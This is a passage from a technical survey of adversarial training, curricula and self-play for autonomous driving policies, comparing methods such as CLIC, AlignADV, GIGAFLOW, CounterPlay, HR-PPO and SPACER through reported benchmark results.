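|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
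| 0% | 19.28 | 21.37 | 19.08 | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.62 | 20.02 | 17.87 | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.06 | 20.02 | 17.75 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| 75% | 17.01 | 19.84 | 17.18 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 16.94 | 19.53 | 16.71 | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

Planned collisions were lowest at an attack share of 100 percent, but a share of 25 percent was enough for half or more of the improvement. The driving scores peaked at 25 or 50 percent. Large shares worsened UniAD's results the most. Its comfort score fell from 0.81 without attacks to 0.40 at a share of 75 percent, which suggests that it learned to swerve or brake harshly. The other two models scored about as well at 100 percent as at 0 percent, or slightly better.

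With ten scenes and one training run per setting, the exact peak means little. The shares of attacks are also overstated, because Xie and colleagues had attacks for only 549 of the 700 training scenes and filled the rest of the adversarial set with original ones. Their "100 percent" mixture therefore contained attacks in about 78 percent of scenes. When they checked planned paths in the original scenes, a larger share of attacks did not lead to more collisions, so their evidence that too many attacks worsen normal driving comes mainly from one model.

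An adversary can also be active for only part of an episode. Wei and colleagues limited theirs to a few steps per episode. They argue that real danger is sparse, so continuous attacks misrepresent it.

Adversarial practice can also change how a policy drives in situations it did not train on. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), a policy trained on generated attacks was tested in new scenarios, where it failed 30 to 37.5 percent less often but its mean acceleration fell by 98 to 131 percent. A fall of more than 100 percent means that the average changed from speeding up to braking.

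### Schedules that follow the policy's results

The simplest schedules change the traffic at set times in training. Srinivasan and colleagues switched directly from ordinary to adversarial traffic, while other designs raise the share or difficulty of adversarial traffic in stages. An adaptive schedule instead adjusts to the policy's current ability.

Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, compared the two approaches. They used a library of 65,494 recorded scenarios in which one to four cars attack on a three-lane highway. An earlier method had generated these against a different driver. Their own method, CLIC, repeats four steps ten times:

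1. Run the current policy on 4,096 random scenarios and note which end in an accident.
2. Train a network on these results to predict accidents from the scenario alone.
3. Apply the network to the whole library and draw 128 scenarios, each with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of an accident.
4. Train the policy on them.

All the scenarios contain attackers, so the experiment varies their difficulty but not the share that include attacks. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. "Newly solved" is the share of previously failed scenarios that the policy passed after training, and "retained" is the share of previously passed ones that it still passed.

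| Training scenarios | Success | Newly solved | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.4 | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| Half random, half recent failures | 76.4 | 58.4 | 87.2 |
| Recent failures only | 77.5 | 60.3 | 87.9 |
| Stages by number of attackers | 76.2 | 58.0 | 87.4 |
| Stages by initial difficulty | 73.0 | 53.2 | 85.0 |
| CLIC | 79.8 | 62.3 | 90.3 |

Training stages based on how difficult scenarios were for the untrained policy did worst, probably because the difficulty ratings soon became outdated. Niu and colleagues write that training only on failures makes the policy forget simple scenarios, but in their results, the policy trained this way retained slightly more of them than the randomly trained one. Success rates varied by one to three points between runs, so only the larger gaps are informative. The tests also reused the training library. CLIC's policy drove more slowly than the randomly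 trained one (28.9 against 31.4 metres per second) and less smoothly, so some of its extra safety may have come from its lower speed.

GA2AD, a newer framework, adjusts the adversary itself. It estimates the risk around the ego vehicle, keeps the attack within a suitable range of intensity and switches the difficulty as the driver improves, according to Liu, Ci and Xu (2026) in *HIT Team Led by Prof. Yusheng Ci and Prof. Ci Liang*, a news release from Harbin Institute of Technology. Collision rates fell by 69 percent in normal tests and 55 percent in adversarial ones, with only a slight loss of speed.

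The team also tested the policies on a real car at a proving ground, feeding virtual traffic into its perception system. The share of situations with less than two seconds to a collision rose from 0.6 to 35 percent. Of the policies tested, one trained with GA2AD had the fewest near-collisions and made the most evasive manoeuvres. These results are for the whole framework and do not isolate the effect of switching the difficulty.

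### AlignADV's avoidable attacks

Mei and colleagues object that a policy's past results may no longer reflect its current ability. AlignADV, which they introduced in June 2026, predicts the current policy's success in a scenario before running it. It also trains the attack generator to produce dangers that a good driver could avoid.

As in CAT, the generator is a motion predictor that proposes 32 paths. For each path, a hand-written expert drives the ego vehicle in simulation. The expert has access to every other vehicle's future path. It brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from a threat behind if the road ahead is clear. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes most of its route.

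AlignADV then pairs a solvable path with an unsolvable one from the same scene and trains the generator with ADV-0's preference loss, but treats the solvable path as the preferred one. Harmless traffic could satisfy this preference on its own. The danger comes from a later step, when AlignADV, like CAT, picks the candidate most likely to hit the car driven by the current policy.

Preference training reduced the number of unsolvable candidates from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05 to 99.87 percent. The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the candidates remained about as dangerous. The solvable shares cover all candidates, and the unsolvable share may have been higher among the attacks chosen for training, which are the most likely to cause a collision.

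### Predicting success from a behavioural fingerprint

AlignADV describes the current policy by recording its steering and acceleration in a fixed set of 149 traffic situations, which include typical driving and moments just before a possible collision. Mei and colleagues call the resulting 298 numbers a behavioural fingerprint. A small network predicted the average success rates of 146 policies from their fingerprints alone, with a mean error of 2.2 percentage points.

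To predict success in a particular scenario, AlignADV takes 20 moments from an earlier drive through it and computes what the current policy would do in each. It also estimates how good those actions are, using the policy's own value networks and those of two expert policies. A network combines all this with the fingerprint and outputs $\hat p$, the predicted chance of success. AlignADV trains this network beforehand on policies saved at different stages of training, then keeps it fixed.

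The predictor was right in 72.9 percent of cases. Among the tenth of cases where it was most confident of failure, 88.5 percent did fail. Mei and colleagues call the fingerprint essential, but their ablation suggests that it adds little. Without it, accuracy was 72.8 percent, and 87.4 percent of the cases in the most confident tenth failed. Removing the sequence of value estimates lowered accuracy to 69.7 percent.

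AlignADV draws scenario $c$ with probability

$$P(c)=\frac{1-\hat p(c)}{\sum_{c'}\bigl(1-\hat p(c')\bigr)}$$

and updates the predictions every 25,000 steps. If three scenarios have predicted success rates of 90, 50 and 10 percent, it draws them 7, 33 and 60 percent of the time. Rutherford and colleagues' score, $p(1-p)$, would give 21, 58 and 21 percent. AlignADV therefore concentrates on scenarios that the policy nearly always fails, which makes sense only if they are solvable. An attack that only an expert with perfect foresight can escape would keep a high weight indefinitely.

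The share of attacks follows a fixed schedule. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, the chance of generating a new attack is

$$\min\bigl(0.9,\;1.8\,t/T\bigr)$$

With $T$ at one million, this is 45 percent at step 250,000 and 90 percent from step 500,000 onwards. The remaining episodes can reuse stored attacks, and AlignADV keeps up to five per recorded scene. If every scene had five stored attacks and all versions of a scene were equally likely, about 98 percent of late episodes would contain an attack.

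### AlignADV's results in normal and adversarial traffic

The experiments used MetaDrive, with 382 WOMD scenes for training and 98 for testing. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives the number of training steps the policy needed to bring its crash rate in normal traffic below 16 percent.

| Attacks and sampling | Crashes, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial | Steps needed |
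|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 18.65 | 73.69 | 40.31 | 65.77 | Not reached |
| CAT, random | 15.95 | 75.73 | 35.77 | 67.68 | 950,002 |
| Solvable, random | 14.79 | 77.84 | 33.27 | 70.10 | 692,842 |
| Solvable, fixed difficulty ratings | 14.70 | 74.47 | 35.50 | 66.21 | 876,497 |
| Solvable, past results | 14.85 | 77.13 | 34.97 | 69.22 | 913,249 |
| AlignADV | 11.80 | 79.30 | 31.37 | 71.66 | 564,274 |

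AlignADV needed 40.6 percent fewer steps than CAT. Much of that reduction came from the solvable attacks, since AlignADV needed only 19 percent fewer steps than random sampling from the same generator. The count excludes the simulations used to label the paths and train the predictor.

Sampling by past results was slower than random sampling and led to no fewer crashes, which supports the argument that old results are misleading. In CLIC's experiment, however, a method based on recent tests beat random sampling. CLIC retests the policy on thousands of scenarios before each round, so its results are more current.

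Training with AlignADV led to three fewer crashes per 100 scenes than random sampling in normal traffic, and two fewer under attack. Crash rates varied by about two to three points between runs, so the gain under attack is uncertain. The AlignADV policy also completed more of its route than any other, so it did not become too cautious overall. A policy can therefore face very frequent attacks in training and still drive well in normal traffic, at least when nearly all of the attacks are avoidable.

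### Effects that still lack a direct test

These experiments test the share of attacks and the rule for selecting scenarios more directly than the timing of attacks. Mei and colleagues did not compare their rising share of attacks with a constant one, so AlignADV's results cannot show whether introducing attacks gradually helps. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* credits its curriculum with preventing the policy from forgetting normal driving. In ordinary traffic, its policy completed 77 percent of the route, compared with 67 percent for CAT's policy, and drove 29 percent faster. But the two methods also generate different attacks, which could explain the difference.

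Testing the claim that strong attacks do harm early in training and help later requires introducing the same attacks at different times while keeping their total number fixed. ADV-0's temperature test held attack strength constant throughout each run, and Xie and colleagues held the share of attacks constant, so neither separates the effect of the attacks' timing from that of their amount.

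## Large-scale self-play without an explicit adversary

Some researchers leave out the adversary. In self-play, copies of one driving policy control all the vehicles in a scene. Each copy has its own destination and earns its own reward, and all their experience trains the same network. No copy is rewarded when another crashes, but the vehicles still obstruct each other.

### How copies of one policy make driving hard

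The difficulty comes from conflicting goals, such as when two cars need the same gap or must cross each other's path. *TerraZero* describes self-play as an automatic curriculum because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that the traffic's behaviour keeps changing as the copies of the policy learn, which produces many dangerous interactions that rarely appear in recordings of human driving.

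In a simple example of this game, two copies of the policy arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each either goes or waits. Each table entry gives the first car's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| First car goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0.5 |
| First car waits | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two payoffs add up to −2, 1.5 or 0, depending on the cell, so the game is not zero-sum. The cars share an interest in avoiding a crash, although each would rather go first. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, point out that most of self-play's successes have been in variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum.

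If nothing distinguishes the two cars, the equilibrium is for each to go with probability 0.4. They crash 16 percent of the time and earn 0.2 on average. If they can use a cue, such as "the northbound car goes first", they never crash and earn 0.75 on average. Two learners taking small steps with such a cue will normally settle on a convention, instead of circling as they do in the merge game. But "the southbound car goes first" works equally well, and nothing in the reward favours the convention human drivers use.

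### GIGAFLOW's simulator

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind in detail. Apple's simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. In one hour it produces 4.4 billion transitions (one transition is one time step for one road user), which amounts to 7.2 million km, or 42 years, of driving. A full training run covers a trillion transitions and 1.6 billion km in under ten days, and costs roughly $8,000 at the paper's estimate of about $5 per million km.

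The simulated worlds are 128 variants of eight CARLA maps, which have 136 km of road in total, made by stretching, skewing and mirroring them. The simulator gives road users random starting points and destinations. It uses no scripted scenarios or human driving data, but traffic jams, zipper merges and blocked roads arise as copies of the policy try to reach their destinations. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. Only cars that started on the right got through after a billion transitions of training, but all of them did after 100 billion.

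As the copies improve, ordinary driving comes to dominate the data, the same problem that Liu and Feng described for recorded traffic. GIGAFLOW therefore discards every transition whose advantage is below 1 percent of a running average of the largest advantage. This removes about 80 percent of the data and more than doubles the training speed. In a shorter run without this filter, the policy levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark. The filter makes better use of rare events but cannot add events that the copies no longer cause.

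### Cautious and reckless drivers from one network

Identical drivers would make for monotonous traffic, so GIGAFLOW varies what each one earns reward for. The penalty for a collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, is

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,v)$$

where the simulator draws the weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 for each driver in each episode. Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1 point, so a crash at 10 m/s costs one driver 1 point and another 4. Other random weights set the penalties for leaving the road, running a red light, uncomfortable driving and driving against the traffic. Most drivers come out fairly careful, some run red lights, and a few drive on the wrong side of the road.

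Each driver's reward weights are part of its input, so one network can learn all these styles, and developers can choose one after training. This is called reward conditioning. A driver does not see the other drivers' weights or destinations, so it has to be ready for both reckless and careful neighbours.

GIGAFLOW also adds faults that no choice of weights would produce. Up to 5 percent of drivers occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at random moments. GIGAFLOW leaves these drivers' experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to drive like them.

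*SHRED* (2026) notes that all of GIGAFLOW's road users follow the same equations of motion, which limits their variety. A simulated pedestrian therefore moves like a very small car and cannot step sideways or turn on the spot.

### Benchmark scores and three million kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one finished policy on three benchmarks without further training. Waymax, a simulator from Waymo, starts from WOMD scenes.

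| Benchmark | Best earlier score | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 90 | 93 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

(The Waymax score is the researchers' own combination of progress, collisions and driving off the road.)

These tests only partly involve human driving, although the paper describes them as tests among human drivers. The vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax start where people were driving, and in Waymax they also follow the recorded paths, but variants of IDM control their acceleration and braking. In CARLA, the other vehicles follow hand-written rules.

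The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers watched all of the collisions and judged only five to be avoidable. They attributed more than half to the IDM vehicles, which sometimes swerved into the ego vehicle, and most of the others to scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. They made these judgements from video and did not test whether another driver could have avoided the collisions, as Mei and colleagues do in their solvability tests.

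The paper's best-known result is that the policy drove 3 million km on average, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For comparison, it cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. An "incident" here is any contact or departure from the road, which is a stricter standard than a police-reported crash. But the traffic was much easier, consisting of 50 copies of the policy, all with the collision weight at its maximum. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored normal traffic lights and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. The result therefore shows how reliably cautious copies avoid each other, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would fare among people or its own reckless copies.

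GIGAFLOW's policy receives the exact layout of the road, while a real car has to work from sensors. Rowe and colleagues trained a similar policy and used it as the teacher for a second policy that sees only images. The student controlled every car in a simplified simulator and learned to copy the paths the teacher would have taken. The researchers then adapted its vision to real camera images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic benchmark, it scored 38.5 out of 100, about the same as the best model trained on human driving (38.1). But on the benchmark's most extreme scenes it scored 21.6, while one of the models trained on human driving scored 32.5.

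### Self-play on recorded scenes

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues asked how many different scenes self-play needs. They trained policies in GPUDrive on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 WOMD scenes, with one small network controlling up to 64 vehicles in each scene. A vehicle earned 1 point for reaching the recorded driver's final position and lost 0.75 each time it collided or left the road.

Policies trained on 10,000 scenes or more did about as well in new scenes as in the ones they trained on. The main policy trained for a day on one GPU. In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81 percent of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44 percent collided and 0.31 percent left the road. Excluding the many cars that start right beside their goals, the reported figures are 99.4, 0.5 and 0.6 percent. About 9 percent of scenes contained at least one failure, and the researchers estimated a crash rate of about one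 every 30 minutes of driving. The worst scenes involved roundabouts, tight corners and crowded junctions.

The policy also had trouble with rare tasks. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of cars that reached them fell from 100 to 53.5 percent. Fifteen minutes of extra training on the same scenes brought it back to 100 percent. Self-play can therefore correct a weakness quickly, but here people had to find it first.

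Every moving car in the tests above was a copy of the policy. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) mainly concerns adding human data to self-play, but it also used IDM traffic to test policies trained without human data. These policies caused a collision in 42.8 percent of tests after training on ten maps, 5.8 percent after 1,000 and 3.2 percent after 10,000. Between 10,000 and 50,000 maps, this rate rose to 3.8 percent, but the share of tests with any collision, whoever caused it, fell from 9.0 to 7.6 percent.

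### What broke in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, reported on an attempt at the University of Tartu to build a system like GIGAFLOW. They want to run it on a real car in their city, so they trained on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They compared two network designs on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes:

| Policy | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction factor | Simulated years of training |
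|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 56 | 0.60 | 630 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 84 | 0.41 | 57 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93 | 97 | 0.95 | 9,500 |

The infraction factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation, which lowers the driving score. The Transformer collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules.

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the policy's red-light violations. In about 84 percent, the car had already passed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises but the Tartu training did not. In the other 16 percent, the policy swung into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the stop line and went through on red. This avoided the simulator's penalty for touching a red stop line, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction. GIGAFLOW seems to have used a similar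 penalty, but its policy committed very few such violations, and Sisask and colleagues do not know why.

Other failures occurred because the policy relied on other drivers to cooperate. It would pull out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither gave way. Blockages of this and other kinds occurred in 17 percent of the CARLA runs. In 11 percent of the Waymax failures that the researchers examined, the policy moved into the lane of another vehicle, which hit it, though a copy of the policy might well have made room.

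The problem with conventions that the bridge game illustrated also occurred in driving. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars crashed, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters despite having priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies had learned to settle who goes first without using the stop lines that human drivers rely on. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39 percent of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them 15 percent of the time.

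The gap in scores does not show that GIGAFLOW's results fail to replicate. The Tartu networks had a tenth as many parameters and much less experience. GIGAFLOW trained on versions of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had never seen them and sometimes stopped halfway through CARLA's tight turns. The rewards also differed. Tartu has many more yield signs than stop signs, so the researchers treated every stop line as a yield line and gave no penalty for driving over one. The study does show that policies with low collision rates in self-play can still seriously disregard the rules that human drivers depend on.

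### CounterPlay and the driver who waits too long

A stronger self-play policy fails mostly by running out of time instead. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested a reward-conditioned policy, trained for 100 billion transitions, with eight kinds of traffic on Distelzweig and colleagues' BehaviorBench. In 1,000 highly interactive scenes, the policy ran out of time in 23.1 percent of runs and caused a collision in only 3.8 percent. In 1,000 random scenes, the figures were 18.5 and 1.9 percent. Timeouts made up about three quarters of all failures. Episodes last only nine seconds, so some timeouts may be reasonable waiting, but the recorded drivers reached the same goals in that time.

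More self-play barely helped, because the policy kept waiting in the same situations. CounterPlay goes back to an earlier moment and tries another driving style:

1. It finds a failed run and looks at the policy's own value estimates over roughly the last six seconds. It restarts from the latest stored moment at which the estimate was still at least halfway between its peak and its level at the failure. With a peak of 0.8 and a final value of 0.2, that is the last moment at 0.5 or above.
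2. It replays the scene from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, by changing the ego vehicle's reward weights. The other cars keep their own styles and react.
3. It keeps a retry only if the ego vehicle reaches its goal safely and no other car crashes or leaves the road that would not have done so, or not so soon, in the original style. The retry then has to succeed again with fresh random draws.
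4. It trains the policy to act in its normal style as it did in the successful retry.

About 41 percent of searches found an acceptable retry, and 88 percent of those passed the second check. The table compares the result with ordinary self-play on the interactive scenes after the same extra billion transitions. Scores are out of 100, and a run scores zero if the ego vehicle misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision.

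| Policy | Score, normal style | Collisions caused (%) | Score, aggressive style | Collisions caused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 3.75 | 69.9 | 4.38 |
| More self-play | 58.7 | 2.17 | 69.5 | 3.12 |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57 | 73.6 | 1.92 |

CounterPlay turned 45.9 percent of the original timeouts into safe arrivals, compared with 4.9 percent for more self-play. Switching the original policy from its normal style to its aggressive style raised the score by more than CounterPlay did in the normal style, so much of the problem lay in the normal style. But the switch also led to more collisions. CounterPlay improved the aggressive style's score and more than halved its collisions.

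Two remedies from earlier sections did little here. An adapted version of CL4AD, which favours scenes that the policy completes only some of the time, scored 58.8. Letting earlier versions of the policy drive some of the cars, to guard against forgetting, scored 58.7. Retrying from an earlier moment without changing style scored 59.8. The policy needed examples of more assertive driving, which neither different scenes nor older opponents provided.

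CounterPlay can only find solutions that fall within one of its five hand-chosen styles. Its check on the other cars applies during training, and Wei, Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished policy causes trouble for surrounding vehicles.

### Whether random rewards can replace an adversary

Random reward weights produce dangerous drivers. Late in the Tartu Transformer's training, 49 percent of collisions involved a driver with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, although only about 19 percent of random pairs would include one. When such a driver was involved, a higher collision weight gave the other driver little protection. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes effort from both drivers.

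A reckless driver is still a much weaker opponent than an adversary. On the one-lane bridge, an ordinary car goes if it thinks the other car is less than 40 percent likely to go. For a car that loses nothing in a crash, the limit rises to 67 percent. Above that it waits, because crossing second is still worth 0.5. The reckless car crashes when it guesses wrong, while a zero-sum adversary crashes on purpose by going when the other car is likely to go. In GIGAFLOW, even the most reckless driver loses a point in a crash at 10 m/s, as much as it gains by reaching a waypoint.

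Reckless drivers also do not target the policy's weaknesses, whereas an adversary will learn to cut in late if the policy handles late cut-ins badly. GIGAFLOW draws its reward weights from the same ranges throughout training, and its filter can only make training focus more on the late cut-ins that happen anyway. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested versions without randomised rewards only on the three ordinary benchmarks, which do not measure how well randomisation prepares a policy for hostile traffic.

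As the copies learn to cooperate, some dangers become rarer in training, such as drivers who refuse to make room for a car that pushes in. If copies nearly always make room, pushing in becomes a habit that is dangerous around drivers who don't. Pedestrians who step out without looking also become rarer, because GIGAFLOW's pedestrians are copies that try not to get hit. In its CARLA tests, pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the cars accounted for 20 percent of the infractions. The blind and suddenly braking drivers bring back some of this danger, but their faults occur at random and will seldom come at the worst possible moment.

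Few studies compare self-play directly with other training methods. In the highway experiments of Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, policies trained by ordinary self-play crashed more in dangerous scenarios than policies trained with a teacher, though both had far less training than GIGAFLOW. In *DriveZero* (2026), letting the policy also drive up to ten of the other cars gave no consistent advantage over training a single ego vehicle in mixed traffic, even with twice as many training updates. Sharing the road with copies of the policy may therefore matter less than the amount and variety of experience that large-scale self-play makes practical.

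## Self-play anchored to human driving data

The Tartu policies seldom crashed into copies of themselves, but they decided who went first without using stop lines. Other drivers would have to learn such a car's habits. To avoid this, several research groups add a little human driving data to self-play so that the policies adopt conventions people already follow.

### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

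In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) used self-play to train ten simulated cars on a grid. Each car earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another car. Across 20 training runs, the cars sometimes learned to keep left and sometimes learned to keep right. Each group did well on its own, but a car scored worse when placed in a group that kept to the other side. More self-play would not fix this mismatch, because both conventions are equilibria, so a car that switches sides alone loses points.

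Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem, because an equilibrium strategy there keeps its guaranteed score against every opponent, but driving is not zero-sum.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then rewarded the learner for matching a few observed actions from the group it would join. Twenty observations, two per car, were enough for it to learn to drive on the correct side of the road. Imitating those observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

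### The penalty, its direction and its weight

Later methods first train a network to imitate human drivers. This network, the anchor, gives a probability $h(a\mid o)$ for each action $a$ when a car observes $o$. Self-play then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(h(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a h(a)\log\frac{h(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

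where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The average runs over situations that the policy reaches in simulation, including many that no human driver in the data encountered.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of $h$ and $\pi$ matters. Suppose people in some situation brake 60 percent of the time, change lanes 39 percent, and accelerate 1 percent.

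| Policy (brake / change lane / accelerate) | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,\pi)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 percent | 2.04 | 0.50 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 percent | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Putting the human model first mainly penalises a policy for dropping something people often do. Putting the policy first penalises it for doing things people rarely do, and penalises dropping a common manoeuvre much less. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) puts the human model first so that the policy would keep its human habits but could still depart from them where a new city required it.

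In the one-lane bridge example, suppose that people let the northbound car go first, so that northbound drivers go 95 percent of the time and southbound drivers 5 percent. If two copies of the policy start out equally likely to go, any positive anchor weight $\lambda$ moves them towards the human convention. If they have already settled on the opposite convention, they still follow it about 95 percent of the time at $\lambda=0.06$, and it disappears only above about $\lambda=0.16$. The anchor should therefore act from the start of training, before the copies have settled.

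At $\lambda=0.06$, a copy that has adopted the human convention departs from it 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the people it imitates. The reward corrects most of the anchor's errors, but a larger weight preserves more of them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger weights made driving more realistic, but fewer cars reached their goals. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a constant weight can also create new equilibria and suggest gradually reducing it to zero, although a constant weight worked in their experiments.

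### Human-regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the penalty to recorded traffic. Their method, human-regularized PPO (HR-PPO), modifies PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained the anchor on 200 WOMD scenes, about 30 minutes of driving. They then ran self-play in the same scenes for 140 million steps, with a penalty weight of 0.06 and a reward only for reaching the goal.

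The table gives percentages in 10,000 unseen scenes. In log replay, the policy controls one car.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions, log replay | Goals reached, log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1 | 14.4 | 44.0 |
| Self-play, no anchor | 8.9 | 27.3 | 67.4 |
| HR-PPO | 6.4 | 14.7 | 76.3 |

The unanchored policy collided three times as often when the other cars were not copies of itself. The anchor removed most of this increase. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the improvement to HR-PPO's driving style, which fits the recorded drivers better, and to the greater distance it keeps from other cars. Extra distance helps in almost any traffic, so the improvement does not come only from matching human driving conventions.

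The two methods had similar reward curves during training, even though the unanchored policy drifted further and further from human driving. The reward therefore cannot be used to detect when copies of the policy are developing their own conventions.

HR-PPO also picked up some faults from the anchor. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions, and cars that replayed the inferred actions left the road in over 12 percent of cases. HR-PPO did not reproduce most of these errors, but its off-road rate rose with the weight on the anchor.

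### A large traffic model as the anchor

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, replaced the small imitation network with CAT-K, a traffic model with about 3.2 million parameters that had learned from far more human driving. CAT-K sees the whole scene. The policy in training has about 65,000 parameters and sees only its surroundings. SPACER puts the policy first in the divergence, which one can write as

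$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,h)=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log h(a)]-H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's actions are. Chang and colleagues also tried a reward of $\log h(a)$ for each action, which corresponds to the first term alone. Without the entropy term, a policy does best by always taking the most likely human action, so it loses the variety of human driving.

Their experiments fit this explanation. They used a Waymo benchmark that scores simulated traffic from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles recorded traffic. Self-play with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69, and adding the KL penalty gave 0.73. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching a goal raised the score to 0.74.

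In the main comparison, SPACER scored 0.741, HR-PPO 0.716 and unanchored self-play 0.710. CAT-K itself scored 0.766 but simulated about a tenth as many scenes per second. Even training with a much smaller anchor that scored 0.636 produced a policy that scored 0.732.

These scores measure how closely the policies' behavior resembles recordings, and Chang and colleagues intended the policies mainly as traffic for testing other planners. Human data also influenced the policies in a second way, because pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during the main training runs.

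### Conventions that come from the map

Wang and colleagues used an anchor trained in Boston, where people drive on the right, for self-play on maps of Singapore, where they drive on the left. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42 percent to around 90 percent. Self-play without an anchor reached 99 percent but was less realistic, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 for realism compared with about 0.76 for self-play with the anchor.

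The cars probably learned to keep left from the simulator, which placed cars and goals in lanes with the correct direction of travel, because the anchor's driving data came from Boston, where traffic keeps right. Some conventions can therefore come from a map, while the anchor supplies habits such as speed and following distance.

Wang and colleagues trained five policies separately and mixed them in the same traffic to check whether each had learned conventions that work only with copies of itself. The mixed groups did as well as groups of identical copies. The team attributes this to anchoring the policies to human driving data, but they tested only anchored policies, so the shared maps and goals might have been enough to make the policies compatible.

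### Spiced self-play: 30 minutes of human data

HR-PPO trained for five days in only 200 scenes because its simulator was slow. In June 2026, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* returned to the idea with a much faster simulator, under the name spiced self-play:

1. Train an anchor on the recorded driving of the Waymo car in 200 scenes of nine seconds each, with a human at the wheel.
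2. Freeze it.
3. Train a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with $\lambda=0.075$. Each car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The strongest competing model was a version of SMART, an imitation model related to CAT-K, trained on the full Waymo dataset. The table gives percentages on 10,000 unseen scenes. A collision counts as at-fault if the other road user was in front of the ego vehicle and the ego vehicle was moving towards it.

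| Policy | Human data for imitation | At-fault collisions, log replay | All collisions, log replay | Off-road, log replay | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
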